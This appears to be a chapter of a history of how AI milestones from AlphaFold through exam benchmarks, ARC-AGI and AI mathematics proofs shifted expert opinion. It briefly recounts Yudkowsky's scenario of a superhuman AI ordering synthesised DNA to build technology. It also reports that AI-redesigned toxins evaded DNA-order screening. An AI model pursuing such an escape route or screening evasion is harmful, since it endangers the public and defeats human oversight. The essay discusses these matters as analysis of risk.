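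In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's amino acid sequence alone should determine its shape. If so, a computer should be able to predict the shape from the sequence, though not by trying every possibility. Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far more than the 10¹²⁰ lines of play that Shannon had estimated for chess.

By the early 1990s several groups were reporting rapid progress, but some had tested their programs on proteins whose shapes they already knew. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up a blind contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found, or are about to find, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences, and independent assessors score the predictions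 without knowing who made them.

The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the one from the laboratory and measure how far each amino acid is from its correct place:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) For example, percentages of 70, 90, 98 and 100 would give a score of 89.5. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that a score of about 20 is close to random and that a model scoring 50 has the right overall fold. Moult informally regarded a score of 90 as competitive with laboratory results.

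The contest left an unusually good record of what experts thought before AlphaFold. After the second round, The New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016, and Lupas and colleagues recall that some people in the field wondered whether they would ever solve the problem.

### The scores of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won. On the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, the best scores rose from around 40 to over 60. But other leading teams had also adopted neural networks, and DeepMind had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

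In 2020 a completely redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 on all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. About two-thirds of its models scored above 90. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives its typical error as 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the anonymous group was either close to solving the folding problem or "they cheated somehow". Kasparov had voiced a similar suspicion about Deep Blue, but the CASP assessors could test theirs. Lupas's laboratory had tried for almost ten years to work out the structure of a cell-membrane protein from X-ray data and failed, so there was no known structure to copy. The laboratory used AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point and readily solved the structure.

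### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold first finds related proteins, many of them from other species, and lines up their sequences in a table with one protein per row. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one may do damage unless the other changes to fit. So if two columns tend to change together, their amino acids are probably close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart on the chain. Biologists had been trying to use this clue since the 1990s.

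AlphaFold 2 keeps a second table that holds its current estimate of the relative position of every pair of amino acids. A neural network of 48 blocks repeatedly updates both tables, using each to improve the other. DeepMind designed the updates to the second table around triangles, because the distances between any three points in a real object limit one another. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart.

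The next part of the network builds the protein's shape. It treats the amino acids as loose pieces that all start at the same point, then moves and turns them into place. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

DeepMind trained the network on the roughly 170,000 known structures. It then had the network predict about 350,000 more, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the known structures. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of laboratory work, because no simple set of rules can check a predicted structure.

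### What "solved" meant

DeepMind announced AlphaFold as "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". The organisers of the CASP contest agreed, with qualifications. In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), one of them described the problem as "largely solved for single proteins". A year later, in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) limited the claim to "single, ordered, proteins", meaning those that settle into a stable shape. DeepMind was also more careful in its scientific paper than in its announcement, and described structure prediction as one component of the protein folding problem.

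Some biologists objected that AlphaFold 2 relied on related sequences, which a real protein does not use when it folds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that its accuracy on the hardest targets of 2020 did not depend on how many related sequences were available. However, DeepMind's larger tests found some loss of accuracy when there were fewer than about 30.

A more basic complaint was that AlphaFold 2 predicts the result of folding without explaining how it happens. In *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) compared this to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why." They wanted a theory that derives the shape from physics and chemistry, much as Newton's physics explained the planetary motions that Kepler had only described. Lupas and colleagues thought that objections about understanding were a matter of semantics,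 but they also called AlphaFold 2 a first step and not the last one.

The two sides in this disagreement were using different, long-standing meanings of "the protein folding problem", so it is mostly not a case of the AI effect, though it looks like one. One meaning was predicting a protein's finished shape. CASP had scored such predictions since 1994, so AlphaFold 2 passed a test that others had set long before. The other meaning was explaining how proteins fold, which scientists had been trying to do since at least the 1960s and which CASP never tested. DeepMind had solved most of the first problem and little of the second.

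Later programs addressed some of AlphaFold 2's practical limits. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of single proteins, but most proteins work with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Another DeepMind program, AlphaMissense, estimates how likely a mutation is to cause disease, which is often what a doctor needs to know. It does not predict how the mutation changes the protein's shape.

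Flexible proteins remained difficult. Lane argues in *Protein structure prediction has reached the single-structure frontier* that AlphaFold 2 and its rivals are limited because they predict one structure, while a protein moves among many. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, a 2024 Quanta article that Fudan University reposted, adds that AI tools still could not show how proteins change over time or behave inside cells. None of these later programs provided the theory that Chen and colleagues wanted.

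### What changed in the laboratory

In July 2021 DeepMind and a European research institute put hundreds of thousands of predicted structures online for free, and a year later they expanded the collection to more than 200 million. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 3 million researchers have used the collection.

Hill and Stein found that structural biologists kept adding experimental structures to the public database at almost the same rate through 2024, even though a computer could now predict the results. Their publications in leading journals also stayed almost the same. But they changed how they worked by using AlphaFold's predictions as templates, which make X-ray data easier to interpret and had been unavailable when no laboratory had solved a similar structure. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that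 by the end of the period AlphaFold templates had gone into more than half of the new structures with no close experimental relative.

Another study seems to contradict this. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the work financially but did not control it. Both findings can be true if the most productive scientists adopted AlphaFold first, since they would have submitted more structures anyway, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot rule this out. Hill and Stein's figures for the whole field are therefore a better guide to whether AlphaFold increased output, and they show little or no increase.

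The evidence is stronger that AlphaFold changed which proteins scientists study. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with those that did not, for which AlphaFold's prediction was new information. By 2024, research on the second group had grown by over 35% relative to the first. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release.

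### The Nobel Prize and the search for drugs

In October 2024, four years after the contest, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for using computers to design new proteins. The prize shows how highly chemists rated the result, but they were not judging whether the program was intelligent.

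Investors hoped that better structures would lead to new medicines, since most drugs work by attaching to a protein. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI. In January 2024 the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic about $82 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion more if the work succeeded. The small share paid upfront suggests that they were interested but far from certain it would succeed. Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025 from Alphabet and outside investors.

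The medical results have come more slowly. Hill and Stein found no increase through 2024 in early drug experiments on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted. Their estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep many experiments secret. When Hassabis and colleagues reviewed AlphaFold's first five years in November 2025, they described Isomorphic's ambition to "one day solve all diseases" but did not mention any Isomorphic drug in human trials.

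Probably the best-known clinical result in AI drug discovery came from another company, Insilico Medicine. In 2025 it published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease. It had used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. The results were encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients. Insilico started the project before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, so the trial provides little evidence about the value of predicted structures. A structure can help chemists design a molecule that fits a protein, but they can't tell from it whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

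### A narrow success or a step towards general AI

AlphaFold clearly changed expert opinion about protein structure. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". No survey seems to have asked the same people about general AI shortly before and after AlphaFold, and the biologists who commented in 2020 were discussing biology rather than general AI.

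Many people took AlphaFold as proof that a narrow system could transform a field. Lupas and colleagues compared biologists to chess players, who have had to get used to machines more capable than they are. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson concluded that AI can make progress on a bottleneck if the problem is clearly defined and the data already exist. Protein structure prediction had 170,000 worked examples and a blind contest to measure progress, which few other scientific problems have.

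DeepMind's founders had set out to build general AI and saw AlphaFold as part of a larger plan. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reports that Hassabis had always described the company's victories in games as stepping stones to AI that helps people understand the world. Five years later, he and his colleagues called AlphaFold a template for speeding up all of science.

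The technical evidence is mixed. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, a method for deciding which parts of the input matter most. Attention came from research on language and is also central to large language models. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that the program did more than match patterns, because at this level of accuracy atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways than the database of known structures contains. In some sense, then, it must have generalised from its training examples. But it generalised only from some proteins to others. Much of the network, including its triangle operations, exists only to handle molecular shapes, and AlphaFold 2 cannot do anything else. It is better evidence that its methods are widely useful than that any one system was becoming general.

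AlphaFold strengthened one argument that AI could be dangerous. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky had described how a superhuman AI might solve protein folding, email DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and use the resulting proteins to build more advanced technology. Critics doubted that even a superintelligence could do the first step without an enormous computer. Yudkowsky said in 2022 that he heard this objection less often after AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had trained in a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors. He was right about that objection, but the rest of his scenario requires designing proteins that work together to do something new, which is much harder than predicting the shape of a natural one.

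### The protein designers' commitments

A narrow program that helps people design proteins could also help someone design a toxin, whether or not general AI is near. Neither DeepMind's announcement nor CASP's press release in November 2020 mentioned misuse. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins, including Baker, published voluntary commitments, and others signed later. They wrote that the benefits of current tools far outweighed the potential for harm, but that future advances might need a new approach to managing risks.

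The signatories agreed to avoid research likely to cause overall harm and to report worrying practices. Their most concrete commitment was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Making a designed protein usually requires ordering DNA, so this is a sensible place for a check. The commitments have no penalties, and unlike AI companies' own thresholds for biological risk, they set no level of ability at which development should stop.

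The statement is good evidence that leading protein designers had begun to treat misuse as their responsibility. It is weaker evidence that AlphaFold caused the change, because the scientists drew it up after a meeting in late 2023, when language models had made AI safety a prominent subject. Protein design also makes screening less reliable, because suppliers look for sequences similar to known threats, and a design program can produce a very different sequence that should fold into much the same shape. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that many redesigned toxins got past the screening software. The team worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of them.

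## Exams and benchmarks: language models since 2020

AlphaFold did only one task, but a large language model can attempt any exam that comes as text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could answer questions on a wide range of subjects, though often badly. The chatbot ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI and others tested these models on exams written for people and on benchmarks that resembled those exams.

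### Why a pass may mean less for a machine

An exam covers only a small sample of what a candidate ought to be able to do. That is usually enough for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as psychologists have known since the early 1900s. A law graduate who can analyse a contract dispute can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, so examiners don't test for that. Exams also looked like a fairer test than chess because they cover many subjects and nobody had designed them with a machine in mind.

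Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the internet, where old exam questions and their answers are easy to find, so a model may remember an answer that it could not have worked out. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 twenty easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The sample is small, but that result is hard to explain unless GPT-4 remembered answers to the older problems.

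The multiple-choice format also helps machines, because each question contains all the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options. A lawyer's client seldom provides either, and IBM had much the same difficulty when it moved Watson from the quiz show to hospitals.

A machine can also be strong in one skill and weak in another that people usually have alongside it. By 2026, models were proving famous theorems, but models of the same generation still made mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% right at the first attempt. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and these models got all four right only 85.8% of the time. Much of that drop is expected,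 since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers.

### The forecasts of 2021

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group set up a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and medicine. The other two test whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and whether it can recognise pictures that someone has altered to mislead it. Some 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June 2022:

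| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. They had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was aggressive. The best system in 2021 had scored 6.9%. MATH's creators had written that bigger models alone would not be enough for substantial progress, and at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far out of reach.

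Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% on the last day of the forecasting period, so the forecast error would have been smaller if the contest had closed a day earlier. Minerva had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its working, and chose the most common answer from many attempts.

The forecasters had some excuses, since the average payout was about $20 a question and the website limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Neither excuse applies to Samotsvety, but it gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% even by then.

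Steinhardt is one of the few people who recorded their expectations in writing both before and after such a surprise. In July 2022 he made new forecasts for the following June, and this time the results (69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU) fell comfortably within his range, so he had raised his expectations by about the right amount. He also worried that the one benchmark where progress had been slower than forecast, which used altered pictures, was the one most closely related to safety.

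### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. According to Tech Brew (2024), other researchers found that GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass everywhere that uses it.

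A percentile is the share of some group that did worse, so it depends on the group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, pointed out that the top-10% figure came from people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the previous July and were trying again, and they tend to score lower than July's candidates. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the group:

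| Compared with | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | 69th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez telling a legal education course that the most accurate comparison was with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the purpose is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Compared with those who passed, GPT-4 was about average overall but wrote worse essays than most. Essays are closer to legal work than multiple-choice questions are, but they are also harder to mark. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but criticised how the original researchers had graded the essays. Those researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress'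 *Stellar or so-so?*.

The blog Boing Boing (2024) covered the recalculation under the headline "chatgpt not that great at bar exam after all", which goes too far. OpenAI had exaggerated how many people GPT-4 beat, but a score of 297 is a pass regardless of how others scored. It remains unclear how much a pass means when the candidate may lack abilities that every human candidate has, and changing the comparison group cannot settle that.

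AI's passing of the bar exam was one of the most publicised results of 2023, and people were still arguing about it a year later. Yet Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) lists it among the milestones that AI passed with little notice.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam and beyond

GPT-3 got 44% on MMLU in 2020, and by early 2025 the best models were above 90%. The benchmark was close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish one system from another. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a replacement with 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects, each with a definite answer that a quick internet search won't find. The best model at the time got 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but that model used software tools, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

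Errors in the questions were a problem as well as saturation. Later checks found questions in Humanity's Last Exam that were ambiguous or had wrong official answers. If a tenth of the official answers were wrong, a perfect candidate would score about 90%, so nobody could tell from a high score how much room for improvement was left. The exam's makers issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

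The company Artificial Analysis (2026) tests AI models and combines the results into an index. In September 2026 it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from the index because models had saturated it. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index by weight, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, deliberately or not. The next day, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert complained in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of what to measure.

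### ARC-AGI and its three versions

The software engineer François Chollet designed a benchmark to avoid most of these problems. He argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can always increase it with more data or programming. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require hardly any knowledge, so memorising the internet helps little. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

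GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles created by François Chollet. Scores rose little for years as models got bigger, then rose sharply after OpenAI trained models to reason at length before answering. In December 2024 its o3 model reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computing. Chollet called this a breakthrough but said o3 was not general AI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He said people would know general AI had arrived when it became impossible to think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

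He and his colleagues at ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, then went looking for more such tasks. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games with no instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The latest figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

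| Version | Early score | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 81.2% in the standard setup, 100% in the developer's own |

The early score on the games comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

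Each new version of ARC-AGI showed that models still lacked something. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap came from the standard test setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of letting GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress its history when it grew long. But tripling 7.8% would give 23.4%, still far below the ARC-AGI-2 score.

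The rest of the gap closed within two months. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in OpenAI's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard setup because it treats all developers alike and because a future general AI should be able to cope with it. That is reasonable for comparing models, but OpenAI's setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the standard setup discards the model's reasoning after every move and the human players could remember theirs.

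High scores no longer require the biggest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 with a freely available model, modest hardware and no internet connection.

### New tests and withdrawn claims

Most of the benchmarks replaced since 2020 were replaced because models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress. Replacing them did not require anyone to change their mind about what the old tests measured, or to deny that the models knew the answers. Artificial Analysis, for example, still called GPQA Diamond exceptional when it dropped the test.

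People withdraw a claim only if they said in advance what passing a test would prove and then, after a machine passes, say it proves less. By that standard, Chollet has withdrawn very little. The Decoder reports that when he launched ARC-AGI-3, he argued that a true general AI would eventually solve it because ordinary people can. That doesn't mean any system that solves it is a general AI, and ARC Prize said at the launch that even a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was one.

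ARC Prize did give up one prediction. It had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. But when compared with about 500 members of the public, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged this and called it a material milestone. Humanity's Last Exam made a smaller retreat. The first version of the paper called the exam "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", while the later published version called it only "expert-level".

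The next version of ARC-AGI, due in early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can come up with really new ideas, according to Faisal. If most people can't do that on demand either, ARC Prize will have given up its rule that ordinary people must find the tasks easy, which made its results so informative. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that Chollet's original search for easy tasks that models fail isn't over, though such tasks are getting rarer and the failures less regular.

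### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited OpenAI's technical report, which contained the exam results. Unusually, people were using a test result directly as a reason for alarm. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no major laboratory paused.

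On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks.

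The lists of names are weak evidence that people changed their minds. Russell had already been warning about advanced AI for years, and a signature includes neither a date nor a probability. Statements from people who said what they used to think are more useful.

### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter change their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His main reason was that GPT-4 seemed to contain far more knowledge than any one person has, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as the brain, so its way of learning might be better than ours. He also argued that thousands of copies of a model can pool what each has learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking. Neither argument depends on an exam score, although the breadth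 of GPT-4's knowledge is roughly what the exams had measured.

Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades, perhaps a century, but by the summer of 2023 he thought it would likely take five to twenty years. When he explained why he had signed the pause letter, he said the latest systems passed the Turing test. He said this two years before the three-party study by Jones and Bergen. He added that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

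Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about AI within about a year. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was clueless about how clueless it was. He and a colleague had asked it when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it gave a date. A year later he said in a podcast interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon be as far beyond people as people are beyond cockroaches. He had always accepted that machines could match human intelligence in principle, but had thought this was too far off to worry about.

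In that interview Hofstadter listed supposedly unreachable goals that machines had reached one after another, including Deep Blue's victory, Go, translation and conversation. In 1996 he had concluded from Deep Blue that chess didn't require thought. He now counted it among the evidence that machines were overtaking people. These views are compatible, because a long run of wrong guesses about what machines can't do is a good reason to distrust the next guess, even if each task turns out to need less intelligence than expected. He remained critical of some of the models' output, and that July he complained in The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

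All three gave reasons beyond any one test, and they seem to have learned more from the models' conversation and the speed of progress than from published scores. They are also famous partly for changing their minds, so their cases can't show how common such changes were. But in AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' median estimate of when machines would be better than people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

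### Those who did not move

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in June 2023 that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that a system that learns only from text has little understanding of the physical world and cannot plan. He had said much the same before ChatGPT. In early 2022, for example, he said that no text model would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but ChatGPT could soon explain this. Although a model might get such questions right and still be unable to plan, LeCun had offered the example as something people could check.

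Gary Marcus didn't believe GPT-4 was close to general AI, but he signed the pause letter because he thought unreliable systems used by millions of people were dangerous enough to justify a pause. The letter cited an earlier paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, but the four criticised the letter for dwelling on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and spreading false information. Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. They disagreed more about what made AI dangerous than about how well GPT-4 had done on its exams.

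### The money that followed

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion that September. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and pictures) was $25.2 billion in 2023, more than eight times the previous year's figure. Total private investment in AI fell slightly that year, so part of the increase came from money moved out of other kinds of AI. Musk, who had signed the letter in favor of a pause, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

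Popularity probably mattered more to investors than exam results. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023, and Microsoft announced its investment seven weeks before OpenAI published GPT-4's bar exam score. Microsoft had seen GPT-4 before the announcement, but with that many potential customers, it did not need to believe that general AI was near in order to invest.

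## Mathematics: from the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. People can debate which computer proof was the first to do this, but by late 2026 it had clearly happened. In sixteen months AI went from a gold-medal score in a school competition to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Several people had recorded probabilities or made bets beforehand, so their errors are easier to measure than in most of the earlier cases.

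### Bets and warnings

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six hard problems worth seven points each. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at some problems and medal cut-offs. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%.

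Christiano and Yudkowsky bet reputation rather than money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky had given that outcome a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, and log₂(16/8) = 1. If no AI had won, the same rule would have given Christiano log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. Both men thought gold unlikely, so onlookers would have learned very little from a failure about which of them to trust.

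Christiano also wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, where "transformative" means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Few people in any of these cases said in advance how much a milestone should change their mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament that year. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, while the participating subject experts gave it 8.6%.

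After the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Yudkowsky wrote that over three decades it had been the one mathematical result that people named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Dated examples are scarcer than his claim suggests. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI that has to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. But Bostrom used that story to illustrate the danger of a badly chosen goal, and did not present a proof as a warning sign.

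The clearest example comes from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes him in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), from a Scientific American article published after the proof. Häggström had also meant to quote a 2019 blog post by Scott Alexander, but when he checked it, he found that Alexander's example was a different problem, P versus NP. His mistake is a good reason not to rely on people's memories of what everyone used to say.

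Others made related claims without predicting danger. In May 2023 a forum post, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, suggested that once AI could beat people at mathematics, nothing else fundamental would be left. In September 2024 Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting the company hoped to solve the Riemann hypothesis with AI.

### From the Olympiad to an Erdős problem

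In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, a gold-medal score, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It solved five problems and missed the sixth, the hardest, so Yudkowsky won the bet, but Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem were sound. By then a gold medal was less surprising than it would have been in 2022, because an earlier Google system had reached silver standard in July 2024. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that some results might generate hype without providing much new information.

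Olympiad organisers already know the solutions to the problems they set. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved an open problem, the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a 3-by-3 grid make 12 such pairs, and a large square grid makes almost 2n. Erdős knew an arrangement that made slightly more, and he conjectured that none could make many more. Specifically, for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. The model disproved this by finding arrangements that exceed the limit. People had chosen the problem, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

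In August the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt conceded his bet against AI writing a paper good enough for a prestigious journal. In March 2025 he had mocked predictions that AI would do everybody's job, and the argument that followed led to the bet. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* tells the story.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the solution to each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

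OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing to produce the 166-page solution, according to *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). But the strategy came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that day, their approach adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify the ripples until they dominate, and then the process repeats on a smaller scale.

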